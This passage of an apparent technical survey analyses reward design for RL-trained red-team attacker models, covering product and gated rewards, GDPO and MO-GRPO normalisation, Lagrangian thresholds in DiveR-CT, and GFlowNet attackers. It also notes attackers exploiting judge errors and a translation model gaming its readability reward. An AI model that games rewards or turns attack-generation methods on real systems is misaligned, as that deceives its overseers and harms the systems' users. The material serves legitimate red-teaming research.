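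Hypervolume has a weakness that the researchers call the dominant outlier effect. Suppose one of 128 outputs scores 0.9 on each of two objectives and the rest score zero. The hypervolume is 0.81, but the average product of the two scores is about 0.006. An attacker trained on hypervolume could therefore get a high reward from one lucky output.

The product's main drawback is that each factor scales the gradient of the others. The derivative of s × f with respect to fluency, f, is the success score, s. When success is 0.9, raising fluency by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward, but when success is 0.01, it adds only 0.001. If the judge gives every question a zero, the attacker learns nothing about fluency. The problem grows with the number of factors. Four scores of 0.8 have a product of 0.41, and if one of them drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.05.

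GRPO partly hides this problem because it divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If every question in a group has a success probability of 0.01, the advantages depend on fluency alone and are as large as usual. But the judge's scores are rarely so uniform. If they range from 0.002 to 0.02, a factor of ten, they affect the product more than fluency scores that range from 0.4 to 0.8, a factor of two. The attacker would then learn mostly from tiny differences between answers that the judge scores as safe, and these differences may be noise.

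A floor stops a low-priority factor from cancelling out the others, as OpenAI's minimum of 0.5 for its length term does. A developer can add one by replacing a factor f with c + (1 − c) × f, where c is the floor. The floor also weakens the product's protection against lopsided texts. With a floor of 0.2 on fluency, X and W both earn 0.252, and with any higher floor the garbled string earns more. A developer who needs fluent questions should therefore keep the fluency floor low.

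Products also require scores that are never negative. Two scores of −0.5 would otherwise multiply to a reward of +0.25.

### The direction of a gate

The two gates in the table above use the same threshold but give the highest reward to different questions. W scores highest when success counts only for fluent questions. X scores highest when fluency is added only for successful questions, because X has already earned 0.9 before the gate applies. A gate protects the objective used as its condition, so the choice of that objective matters more than the exact threshold.

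Unlike a product, a gate gives no credit for getting closer to the threshold. With a fluency threshold of 0.4, a question scoring 0.39 earns no more than one scoring 0.05, and a question scoring 1.0 earns no more than one scoring 0.4. An attacker that starts with only garbled strings would get no extra reward for making them more fluent until they reached the threshold. If the condition is a yes/no score, a product and a gate are the same, as in PIPETTE's coverage reward, which multiplies novelty by success.

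### Pareto-based selection in a text attack

The policy gradient needs a single number for every text, so Pareto-based selection fits more naturally into a search. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) used this kind of selection to attack text classifiers in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*. Their evolutionary algorithm, HydraText, replaces words in a text until the classifier changes its label, while minimising the number of replacements.

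HydraText keeps a population of versions of a text, starting with the unaltered one. At each step it picks a version at random and makes three new ones from it, by replacing another word, restoring an original word, and exchanging one replacement for another. The two main scores are how strongly a version fools the classifier and how few words have changed, with similarity in meaning used only to break ties. A new version joins the population if no stored version dominates it, and it replaces any stored versions that are no better than it on either main score.

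All successful versions get the same top score for fooling the classifier, so the number of changed words decides between them. If the population contains a success with five replacements and the search finds one with three, the algorithm discards the one with five. The population can therefore contain at most one success, which is the algorithm's final answer, so nobody has to choose weights. Failed versions with fewer changes than the current success stay in the population, and one more replacement may turn one of them into a better success.

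Some services return only the predicted label, so an attacker cannot tell how close a failed attack came to succeeding. In that case, HydraText scores failed attacks by the number of words changed. Changing more words improves this score but worsens the other objective, so failed attacks with different numbers of changes never dominate one another, and the algorithm keeps trying random replacements until an attack succeeds.

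Liu, Lu and colleagues tested HydraText on 44,237 texts from five datasets, with up to 6,000 queries per text. They report success rates competitive with those of five earlier methods and less noticeable changes, which a study with human raters supported. The targets were older classifiers such as BERT, so the results show how the selection rule performs in a fairly easy setting. The method also has to start a new search for each text.

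Dominance becomes less useful as the number of scores grows. If the scores are independent, the chance that one of two random texts dominates the other is 1/2 with two scores and 1/8 with four. Most texts are then not dominated by any other, and the developer still has to choose among them.

### How GRPO distorts a composite reward

Most developers add their rewards together and then let GRPO normalise the total. *GDPO*, a paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA, shows that this can erase differences between texts. They propose normalising each reward within the group before adding them:

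Aᵢ = (sᵢ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s) + (fᵢ − mean of f) / (standard deviation of f)

A second step normalises these totals over the whole training batch, so that advantages don't grow as developers add rewards. The method's full name is group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation.

Suppose the recipe attacker writes four questions, each scored yes or no for success and for fluency. The table gives their advantages, computed without the batch step. In the gated rows, fluency counts only if the question succeeds.

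| | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Normalise separately, then add | +1.58 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Gate, add, then normalise | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Gate, normalise separately, then add | +2.73 | +0.42 | −1.58 | −1.58 |

With the usual method, the last three questions get the same advantage, so the attacker cannot learn to distinguish an unfluent success from a fluent failure. Multiplying the two scores has the same result, because all three products are zero. Normalising each score separately distinguishes them, but it penalises the successful, unfluent question most, which is the opposite of what most red teams would want.

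This happens because the size of each penalty depends on how common the failing is within the group. If a share p of the texts pass a yes/no test, the gap between passing and failing after normalisation is

1 / √( p(1 − p) )

Two of the four questions succeed, which gives a gap of 2. Three are fluent, which gives a gap of 2.31, so fluency counts for more. In a group of 16 with only one unfluent question, the fluency gap would be 4.13.

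The same formula helps when success is rare. Suppose that 1 question in 16 succeeds but is unfluent, while 8 of the others are fluent but fail. Adding the scores before normalising gives the success and the fluent failures the same advantage. Normalising each score separately gives the success +2.87 and each fluent failure +0.74. Separate normalisation could therefore be useful against a well-defended target, but as the attacker improves and failures become rare, it would magnify the penalties for those failures.

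A developer can correct the order in the four-question example by giving fluency a weight below about 0.87 after normalisation, but the right weight changes with every group. The gate corrects the order without tuning, even with ordinary GRPO.

Normalising each reward separately also helps with fewer groups than Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest. They consider three texts with scores of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each text's total is 1, so ordinary GRPO provides no training signal. They expect their method to produce nonzero advantages, but if the two rewards have equal weights, each text's normalised scores cancel. The same happens in any group where every text passes exactly one of two yes/no tests. If every question in a group is successful or fluent but not both, neither method gives the attacker a training signal.

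### Rewards with unequal spread

Adding rewards before normalising also favours whichever reward varies most. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) analysed this in *MO-GRPO*. For very large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

σᵢ / √( σ₁² + σ₂² + … )

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i. Suppose success probabilities against a well-defended recipe assistant have a standard deviation of 0.05, while fluency scores have one of 0.25. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.98 with fluency and 0.20 with success, although the developer gave both the same weight. Normalising each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71.

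The main test was translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained to translate English into Japanese, the readability score varied more. GRPO raised it from 0.67 to 0.90, while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to answer in English, which scored well on readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. With separate normalisation, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, chose this model's translations over the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the GRPO model's.

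Something similar happened with Chinese. The table shows how often Llama's output was not in Chinese, and how often GPT-4o-mini preferred Llama's output to the untrained model's. In the repaired version, the researchers added a large penalty for answers in the wrong language.

| | Not Chinese | Preferred | Not Chinese, repaired reward | Preferred, repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
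| Separate normalisation | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Fixing the faulty reward removed most of the difference between the methods. Separate normalisation limited the damage from an exploitable reward, but a developer who had noticed and fixed the fault could have done almost as well with ordinary GRPO.

Another test combined a reward for answer quality, scored by a reward model that tends to prefer long answers, with a reward for closeness to a reference length. Normalising the rewards separately left both scores close to their starting values. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the best outcome when objectives conflict. It avoids sacrificing one objective for the other, but an attacker that barely improved would be of little use to a red team.

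Equalising the spread also amplifies differences that don't matter. Suppose one question has a success probability of 0.9 and a fluency of 0.97, while three others each have a success probability of 0.1 and a fluency of 0.99. After separate normalisation, the fluency difference of 0.02 exactly cancels the success difference of 0.8, and all four questions get an advantage of zero.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once before training and keeping those values fixed. This avoided reward hacking almost as well, which suggests that having a sensible scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. A fixed scale would leave the fluency difference of 0.02 small. But the right scale varied between kinds of text in their data, and for an attacker it would also change as its success rate rose.

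### Tests of separate normalisation

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested their method on tool use, mathematics and programming. For tool use, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B five times with each method, rewarding both correct calls and correct formatting. Separate normalisation averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which some developers use for other reasons. This variant reached almost the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO but never learned the format.

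The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, normalising the two rewards separately produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one, so the paper's claim that the method consistently outperforms GRPO holds for length but not quite for accuracy.

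Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so the model learned to write short answers almost regardless of the weight. An attacker facing a well-defended target might do the same with fluency, because writing a clear question is easier than writing one that succeeds.

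The researchers then added a gate that rewarded short answers only if they were correct. The table shows the AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

| | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate normalisation | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with the gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalisation with the gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate and separate normalisation improved accuracy by similar amounts. The gate added 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with separate normalisation, while separate normalisation added 2.9 points without the gate and 4.4 with it. The gate also made changes in the weight on length more predictable in their effects, but it led to more overlong answers, as expected from a rule that puts correctness first.

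None of these experiments trained an attacker. Other developers have used the method for tasks such as rewriting prompts for image generators (*APE*, 2026) and training a search agent (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026). PIPETTE applies it to attack generation, normalising the success, format and coverage rewards separately because He and colleagues expect the yes/no rewards to vary more and outweigh the coverage score. PIPETTE also differs from the methods it is compared with in several other ways, so its better results cannot be credited to the normalisation.

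### Weights that change during training

Lu and colleagues adjust the weights during training, arguing that some objectives are easier to learn and soon need less attention. They tested two methods, mostly on mathematics problems, with rewards for accurate, short and clearly reasoned answers.

Lu and colleagues' simpler method keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2. The number is larger when the model's latest validation results extend the Pareto front of its earlier ones. This changes how much a training step counts but not the balance between objectives. It should have no effect on standard GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the multiplier. They report differences with GRPO, some better and some worse, but these probably reflect chance unless their version of GRPO leaves out the division.

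The other method changes the weights themselves. After each step, the weight of objective i becomes

wᵢ × exp( c × ∇Jᵢ · Σ ∇Jₖ )

and the algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here ∇Jᵢ is the direction in the model's parameters that most improves objective i, the sum runs over all the objectives, and c sets the speed. An objective gains weight relative to the others if its own gradient is large and points the same way as theirs.

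With GRPO and Qwen3-8B, this method reached an average accuracy of 0.836 with 650 tokens per answer and a clarity score of 0.980. The best fixed weights in the same experiment gave the same accuracy with 831 tokens and a clarity score of 0.948. The learning-rate schedule may explain part of this advantage. In the paper's other main experiment, which kept the learning rate constant, fixed weights that emphasised short, clear answers reached an accuracy of 0.837 with 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.970.

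The rule could also work badly for attack generation. Suppose success has the gradient (2, 0) and fluency has (−1, 0.5), so improving one tends to harm the other. The gradients add up to (1, 0.5), which gives success a score of 2 and fluency a score of −0.75. With c = 0.1, ten such steps would take the weights from 50% each to 94% for success and 6% for fluency. The rule favours the stronger objective in a conflict, regardless of the developer's priorities. Lu and colleagues did not test attackers, but they found limited gains with two models for which shorter answers reduced accuracy. A developer who needs a minimum level of fluency would want its weight to rise whenever fluency falls short, as it does with a Lagrange multiplier.

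## Constraints and thresholds in place of fixed weights

To choose a weight, a developer has to decide how much diversity or fluency to give up for more success. It is often easier to set a minimum success rate, which makes success a constraint instead of a score to maximise. The recipe company might want an average success rate of at least 70% and, among the attackers that reach it, prefer the one with the most varied questions.

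### How a multiplier replaces a weight

Let V(π) be the average of everything the attacker π should still maximise, such as novelty, and let S(π) be its average success score. With a threshold τ, the problem is

maximise V(π) subject to S(π) ≥ τ

Developers usually add the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative:

L(π, λ) = V(π) + λ × ( S(π) − τ )

Training adjusts the attacker to make L as large as possible, while a separate rule adjusts λ to make L as small as possible. For any given λ, the attacker's reward for a text is its novelty plus λ times its success score, so λ acts as the weight on success. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint. After each batch, the rule is

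λ ← max( 0, λ + η × (τ − S) )

where η sets the speed. The multiplier rises when average success is below the threshold and falls when it is above.

Suppose τ is 0.7, η is 2 and λ starts at 1. The recipe attacker can write a familiar cookbook question, which scores 0.9 for success and 0.2 for novelty, or a new kind of question, which scores 0.3 for success and 0.9 for novelty.

| | Average success in the batch | Shortfall | λ afterwards | Reward, cookbook question | Reward, new question |
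|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| First update | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 1.64 | 1.38 |
| Second update | 0.65 | 0.05 | 1.7 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| Third update | 0.80 | −0.10 | 1.5 | 1.55 | 1.35 |

The new question earns more reward at the start, but the cookbook question earns more after the first update. The third batch exceeds the threshold, so λ falls, but the cookbook question still earns more until λ drops below about 1.17. That would take two more updates if average success stayed at 0.80.

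### DiveR-CT

In DiveR-CT, Zhao and colleagues turned attack success and fluency into constraints. They argue that a red team has little reason to prefer an answer with a toxicity score of 0.96 to one with 0.83, especially since the classifier is imperfect and people might rank the two answers the other way round. The KL penalty, the entropy bonus and two novelty rewards stayed in the objective, with the weights from curiosity-driven red teaming.

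The attacker and the target were both versions of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions, and each run produced 512,000 attacks. Zhao and colleagues set thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for the average toxicity probability of the target's answers. They then adjusted the success weight of the curiosity-driven attacker until its ASR was similar. The table shows averages over three runs. Its diversity scores cover only successful attacks, and higher scores mean more diversity.

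| | ASR | 1 − Self-BLEU | Vendi score, wording | Embedding distance | Vendi score, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward and KL penalty only | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity-driven, weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity-driven, weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.559 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
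| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.964 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity-driven, weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.969 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

DiveR-CT beat the curiosity-driven attacker on all four diversity measures at every level of attack success. Its ASR also stayed close to the threshold, whereas the curiosity-driven attacker's ASR was hard to control through its fixed weight. Lowering that weight from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced the ASR by 18 points, and lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 reduced it by another 25. When the researchers gave the curiosity-driven attacker DiveR-CT's nearest-neighbour novelty reward and left the weight at 0.4, the ASR dropped from 69.2% to 48.1%. A developer using fixed weights would have to search for a new weight after every such change.

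### What the threshold secures

Zhao and colleagues write the constraint as if it applied to every attack and answer, but they enforce it only on average because, they argue, red teaming has no strict output requirements. The same average toxicity can give very different ASRs, since an answer counts as a success if its toxicity probability is above 0.5. With an average of 0.7, the ASR would be 100% if every answer scored exactly 0.7, and 70% if 70% of the answers scored 1 and the rest scored 0. It could be as low as about 40% if the successes scored 1 and the failures scored just under 0.5.

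The reported ASRs of 86.9%, 68.6% and 48.5% are what a mixture of clear successes and clear failures would produce, but they do not prove that this happened. Successes averaging 0.81 and failures averaging 0.45 would also give an average of about 0.7 with an ASR of 68.6%. Unlike the mixture, though, this explanation needs a separate coincidence for the ASR to match each of the three thresholds.

A red team can discard the failures, so a mixture may be acceptable, but it weakens the argument for the constraint. At any given λ, an attack that scores 0.96 still earns 0.13 × λ more than one that scores 0.83. A developer who wants both to earn the same reward for success could give every attack above 0.5 a success score of 1 and every other attack 0. Requiring an average of 0.7 would then apply the threshold to the ASR itself.

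Chatbot developers face the same limitation when they cap average harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a constraint on the whole distribution of harm scores.

Because the constraint applies to an average, it may also produce the same attacker as a fixed weight. If λ settles at 1.3, the attacker maximises novelty plus 1.3 times success, as it would with a fixed weight of 1.3. In the ideal case, the constraint saves the developer from searching for that weight but does not find a better attacker. The exception is a tie, such as the one between garbled strings that work and fluent questions that fail. The constraint then selects a mixture that meets the threshold, but it does not favour single questions that are both fluent and successful.

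### Where the extra diversity comes from

If the right fixed weight has the same optimum as the constraint, DiveR-CT's greater diversity must have another explanation. One possibility is its novelty reward, which compares each attack with its nearest neighbours instead of the full history. In two pairs of attackers in the ablations, both attackers use the same kind of novelty reward, so they differ mainly in whether they use constraints or fixed weights.

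| | ASR | 1 − Self-BLEU | Vendi score, wording | Embedding distance | Vendi score, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, fixed weights | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.559 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| Full history, constraints | 69.2% | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.411 | 0.117 |
| Nearest neighbours, fixed weights | 48.1% | 0.834 | 0.848 | 0.387 | 0.102 |
| Nearest neighbours, constraints | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.969 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

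The constrained attackers have higher Vendi scores in both pairs, by more than the reported standard errors, while Self-BLEU hardly differs. Changing fluency from a constraint back to a reward made little difference, so the success constraint probably matters more than the fluency constraint.

The way λ changes during training may explain this. In a run that Zhao and colleagues plot, λ quickly reached its maximum of 10 and stayed there for about 200 steps. They rescale the weights to add up to 1, so if the multiplier for fluency was still at its initial value of 1, success had 83% of the weight, and the KL, entropy and novelty terms together had 8%. The attacker would then have learned to succeed before it learned to vary its attacks, an order that a constant weight cannot impose. DiveR-CT also estimates the values of success, fluency and the remaining rewards separately, which might help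 on its own. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

Matching the ASRs ensures that no attacker is more varied merely because it succeeds less often, and excluding failures ensures that no attacker gets credit for varied attacks that don't work. But the same embedding model supplied the novelty reward and measured diversity of meaning, so superficial variety could have raised both scores.

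Some of DiveR-CT's advantage disappears on Distinct-3, which was not part of the reward. Distinct-3 is the number of different three-word sequences in a collection divided by the total number. DiveR-CT was well ahead at the highest ASR level (0.555 against 0.444) but behind at the middle level (0.648 against 0.673). Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe it as consistently better on such measures. They also observe that DiveR-CT favoured requests for humour, satire or sarcasm, so it may have found fewer tactics than the embedding measures suggest.

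In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) reimplemented five attackers with the same PPO code and concluded that constrained training works better. This only weakly supports a success threshold, because their version of DiveR-CT constrains only gibberish. Their evaluation also excludes texts that exceed the gibberish limit, which favours attackers trained to stay below it.

### Stronger targets, another classifier and safety tuning

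Zhao and colleagues tested the attackers on two safety-trained models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and left the curiosity-driven attacker's success weight at 1.0. DiveR-CT, with a threshold of 0.6, succeeded more often and produced more varied attacks. The comparison shows the convenience of a self-adjusting weight, but the curiosity-driven attacker might have done much better with a retuned weight.

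The researchers set the threshold at 0.6 to match the ASR of the attacker trained only on success, but that ASR is doubtful. In all six examples the paper prints of this attacker against the two Llama models, the target refused, yet the classifier gave the refusals toxicity scores of 64% to 83%. An attacker may therefore have been able to reach the threshold only through the classifier's errors.

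In another experiment, the researchers replaced the toxicity classifier with Llama Guard 2, which covers more kinds of harm. DiveR-CT again produced more varied attacks than the curiosity-driven attacker, with a semantic Vendi score of 0.110 against 0.070. It was also the only attacker to find attacks related to computer security.

The DiveR-CT paper safety-tuned a separate copy of the GPT-2 target on each method's successful attacks, paired with refusals and mixed with twice as many ordinary instructions and answers. For DiveR-CT and the curiosity-driven attacker, it used attacks from the middle settings. The target trained on DiveR-CT's attacks best resisted three separate collections of red-team prompts, and the one trained on curiosity-driven attacks came second. The tuning mostly did not reduce general abilities. The result suggests that varied attacks make better training data, at least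 for a small model from 2019, but the constraint's contribution cannot be isolated because DiveR-CT also had a different novelty reward.

### Thresholds against overoptimisation

A threshold can also mark the point where a score stops being informative. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used thresholds this way to limit overoptimisation in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for resembling the reply a person had given and another for having the same intent, such as asking or informing. They first trained on each reward alone, and a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward level at which the evaluation score peaked a *proxy point*.

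The two rewards were correlated, so the best pair of reward levels differed from the levels that were best for each reward separately. Moskovitz and colleagues estimated the best pair by fitting a surface to the data and used those levels as thresholds. They then trained new models to stay close to the original while meeting both thresholds. One version had to reach or exceed each threshold, and another had to match it exactly. Both got better evaluation scores than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten runs to choose the weights and ten to find the thresholds. Moving the thresholds up or down by 10% made the results worse.

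The exact version did slightly better at the end of training. Its multiplier can become negative, which penalises a score for rising above the threshold. The multiplier for a minimum threshold can't go below zero, so it can stop encouraging a higher score but doesn't prevent one. In the experiment with minimum thresholds, one score kept rising past its threshold. DiveR-CT also uses minimum thresholds.

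Half of the evaluation score measured text diversity and half measured word overlap. The researchers chose these measures because they would rise and then fall as the model optimised the two rewards. The experiment therefore shows that constraints can hold a model near a known peak, but not that the peak matches what people prefer. To find a proxy point for an attack judge, a developer would need people to check flagged answers at several stages of training.

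Zhao and colleagues tested for overoptimisation by scoring their attacks with a second toxicity classifier not used in training. The ASR of the attacker trained only on success fell sharply. At each of the three levels, DiveR-CT had a higher ASR on the second classifier than the curiosity-driven attacker. This is consistent with their view that a threshold reduces overoptimisation, although a more varied attacker may also depend less on any one quirk of a classifier. There is some doubt about the test, because the main text names a second classifier built for Danish, while the appendix names one for English.

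### Oscillation and delay

Multipliers tend to oscillate. While average success is below the threshold, λ keeps rising, and it is still high when the attacker reaches the threshold. Success therefore overshoots, λ falls too far, and success drops below the threshold again. Moskovitz and colleagues note that, even under favourable assumptions, the standard method guarantees convergence only for the averages of the model and the multipliers over training. In one of their runs, both the scores and the multipliers swung widely. They expect the oscillation to be worst for thresholds in the middle of a reward's range.

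A chatbot developer needs one finished model, so convergence on average is of little use. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that averaging a large model's parameters over training is not feasible, and uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead changes the updates so that the final model converges.

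If a red team keeps every attack written during training, its collection averages over the oscillations. Zhao and colleagues saw oscillations in both the toxicity score and λ, and they think these helped because each drop below the threshold acts as a small reset, after which the attacker explores new topics. They did not test this by damping the oscillations. A developer who wants to reuse the finished attacker still has to check whether training stopped at a high or low point.

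Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat setting the multiplier as a control engineering problem. The usual rule adds up all past shortfalls. They add one term based on the current shortfall and another based on how fast it is changing, which reduced oscillation and overshoot in their experiments. In the recipe example, the third batch changes the shortfall from 0.05 to −0.10. Adding 4 times this change to λ would lower λ from 1.5 to 0.9, and the new question would immediately earn more than the cookbook question.

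Other details of the update also affect the delay. Moskovitz and colleagues found that momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, kept multipliers high for too long after the model had met a constraint. They also limited the multipliers with a smooth curve. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found in a reimplementation that such a curve slowed the multipliers' response, and replaced it with a simple cut-off.

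Zhao and colleagues' published rule multiplies λ by exp(0.2 × λ × shortfall), so λ responds much faster when it is high. If success exceeds the threshold by 0.1, one update takes λ from 10 to 8.2. If success then falls short by 0.1 when λ is 0.1, one update raises λ only to 0.1002. Zheng and colleagues use a rule that considers only whether the attacker has violated the constraint, not by how much. They report that it made the multiplier more stable and reduced gibberish.

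### Thresholds out of reach

If no attacker can meet the threshold, λ keeps rising. Suppose the best possible recipe attacker has an average success of 0.3 and the company asks for 0.7. With the rule used in the table, λ rises by at least 0.8 at every update. By the time a cap stops it, success has most of the weight, and the attacker is under nearly the same pressure to collapse as one trained on success alone. Training also strongly rewards exploiting the judge's errors, which may be the attacker's only way to reach 0.7.

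Even an achievable threshold can cause problems early in training. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes how the sum of past violations grows rapidly when a constraint is tight and the model starts far from meeting it. The paper replaces the sum with a running average that gives older violations progressively less weight. For example, if an attacker misses its threshold by 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.1, the sum is 1.1 even though the attacker has almost reached the threshold. A running average that starts at zero and moves halfway towards each new value would be about 0.23.

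When there are several constraints, a model may be able to meet each threshold alone but not all of them together. Moskovitz and colleagues had this problem when they let a search procedure choose both thresholds during a single training run. They started the search near the untrained model's scores and gave each pair at most an eighth of the training time. A developer of an attack generator could train one attacker on success alone, have people check what it achieves, and set the success threshold below that level.

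Raising λ may not help against a very well-defended target, because it cannot distinguish between attacks that all score zero. *PISmith* (2026) uses no threshold and instead amplifies the successes in a group when they are rare, but it also needs at least one success.

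## Sampling in proportion to reward, and training against a changing target

The methods described so far train the attacker to maximise reward, and add further rewards or constraints to stop it from settling on a few texts. Another approach trains the attacker to sample each text with a probability proportional to its reward. If the cookbook question has a reward of 6, the Texan-oven question 3 and a question about an old gas stove 1, the attacker should write them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas an attacker that maximises expected reward would write only the cookbook question.

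### How a GFlowNet learns the proportions

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to sample in this way. Researchers have also used them to search for molecules, materials and biological sequences.

The name comes from a comparison with flowing water. A quantity Z enters at the empty text and divides at each token according to the attacker's probabilities, so the amount that reaches a finished text x is Z × π(x). Training tries to make that amount equal to the reward R(x) for every text, which is possible only if Z is the sum of all the rewards. The usual training rule for language models is *trajectory balance*, which minimises

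L(x) = ( log Z + log π(x) − log R(x) )²

Adding up the rewards of all possible texts is infeasible, so training estimates that sum, Z, along with the attacker's parameters. In the example, Z is 10. If the attacker writes the stove question 1% of the time instead of 10%, the loss for that question is (log 10 + log 0.01 − log 1)², or about 5.3, and training makes the question more probable. At 10%, the loss is zero and training stops raising the probability.

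The rule works for any text whose reward the developer knows, whoever wrote it. The policy gradient is an average over what the current attacker writes, so texts from a much earlier version can bias the estimate. A GFlowNet, however, can train on a *replay buffer*, a store of past texts. If the attacker wrote one successful question about the Texan oven early on and has rarely written one since, the buffer can supply it again, so the attacker doesn't have to rediscover the tactic by luck.

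### The same optimum as a KL penalty

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, brought GFlowNets to attack generation. Their reward has a success term and a fluency term, each with its own temperature:

log R(x) = (1/β) × average of log p(failure | x, y) + (1/γ) × log π_ref(x)

Here p is the judge's probability, and the average is over several answers y from the target. Lowering β strengthens the preference for success, while lowering γ strengthens the preference for text that the reference model finds likely. An attack whose answers all score 0.9 gets 357 times the success reward of one whose answers all score 0.5 at β = 0.1, but only 1.8 times as much at β = 1. Averaging logarithms penalizes unreliable attacks. An attack with one answer at 0.99 and another at 0.01 gets the same success term as one with both at about 0.10.

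If γ is 1, then R(x) equals π_ref(x) × exp(S(x)/β), where S(x) is the average log score. Dividing by Z gives the KL-penalised optimum derived earlier, with S(x) as the reward. *Active Attacks* and *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) both set out this equivalence. A γ above 1 has the same effect as adding an entropy bonus. The KL penalty then has weight β/γ and the bonus has weight β × (1 − 1/γ), so both weights are 0.05 when β = 0.1 and γ = 2.

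Sampling in proportion to reward therefore can't prevent collapse by itself, because a low β magnifies small differences in score, as a weak KL penalty does. If the cookbook answers all score 0.60, the oven answers all score 0.59, and the reference model writes both questions equally often, the ideal GFlowNet attacker writes 1.2 cookbook questions for each oven question at β = 0.1, but about 20 million at β = 0.001.

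The direction of training is also the same if the attacker learns only from its own latest texts. Averaged over those texts, the gradient of the trajectory-balance loss is

2 × average of [ ∇ log π(x) × ( log π(x) − log R(x) ) ]

The term with log Z drops out because the average of ∇ log π(x) is zero. The remaining term is twice the gradient of the reverse KL divergence from the attacker to the ideal distribution, which the KL-penalised policy gradient also follows. *Beyond Mode Collapse* makes a similar criticism of FlowRL, a GFlowNet-based method for reasoning tasks, and concludes that FlowRL can still settle on a few kinds of answer.

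If the reward and temperatures match, any advantage must come from the training procedure, and the most obvious candidate is the replay buffer. Bartoldson and colleagues built a system in which several copies of the attacker keep adding texts to a shared buffer while a separate processor trains on them. They report at least a fourfold speedup, including for red teaming. They alternate between training on recent texts and on texts chosen by reward, because they expect that using only high-reward texts could itself cause collapse.

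### Exploration, then supervised training

Lee and colleagues trained their attacker in two stages. In the first, they trained it with trajectory balance on a roughly even mixture of new texts and texts from the buffer. They sampled some of the new texts at temperatures between 0.5 and 2.0 for variety, and saved every text that passed thresholds for both success and fluency. In the second stage, they reset the attacker to its original parameters and trained it to imitate the saved texts, weighting them equally.

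The researchers added the second stage because the temperatures were hard to balance. The paper gives three grammatical attacks that all score highly for success but have fluency terms of −83, −88 and −26. Under the ideal distribution, the third is more than 10²⁴ times as likely as either of the others, partly because it is about half as long and the fluency term adds up log-probabilities without dividing by length. A lower β would give success more weight but could lead the attacker to exploit the judge's errors. When the researchers tried values of β from 0.01 to 1, the first stage alone lost much of either its diversity or its success. The choice of β mattered far less after the second stage.

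The main experiments used a GPT-2 attacker and five targets. The researchers trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-trained model from 2024, then tried 1,024 of the attackers' texts on Gemma and on other models. The table gives the success rates, each averaged over five runs.

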